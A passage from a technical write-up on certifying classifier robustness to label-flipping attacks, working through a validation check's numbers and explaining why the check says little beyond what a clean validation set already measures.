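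On the two clusters with 10% of labels flipped, Λ is 0.0226 and the limit on the corrupted pull is 0.048n. With γ = 0.12 and τ = 0.06, a validation example passes if more than 56% of the training examples lie within 0.06 of it. About 90% do for nearly every validation example. If 1,000 independent validation examples all pass, β is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This calculation does not depend on the number of features because the check covers only one direction.

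The neighbours must come from the training set, because counting them within the validation set would miss any pancakes that are empty in a very small training sample.

The lemma also assumes a margin of γ, which the check cannot confirm. A classifier that separates the validation examples with margin γ is weak evidence for this assumption unless the examples far outnumber the features.

A clean, labelled validation set also measures the clean error directly, and about as precisely. The check is therefore more useful for explaining why a classifier withstood an attack than for finding out whether it did. Talwar gives no worked example of the check, and none of the attack experiments or certificates described above includes it.
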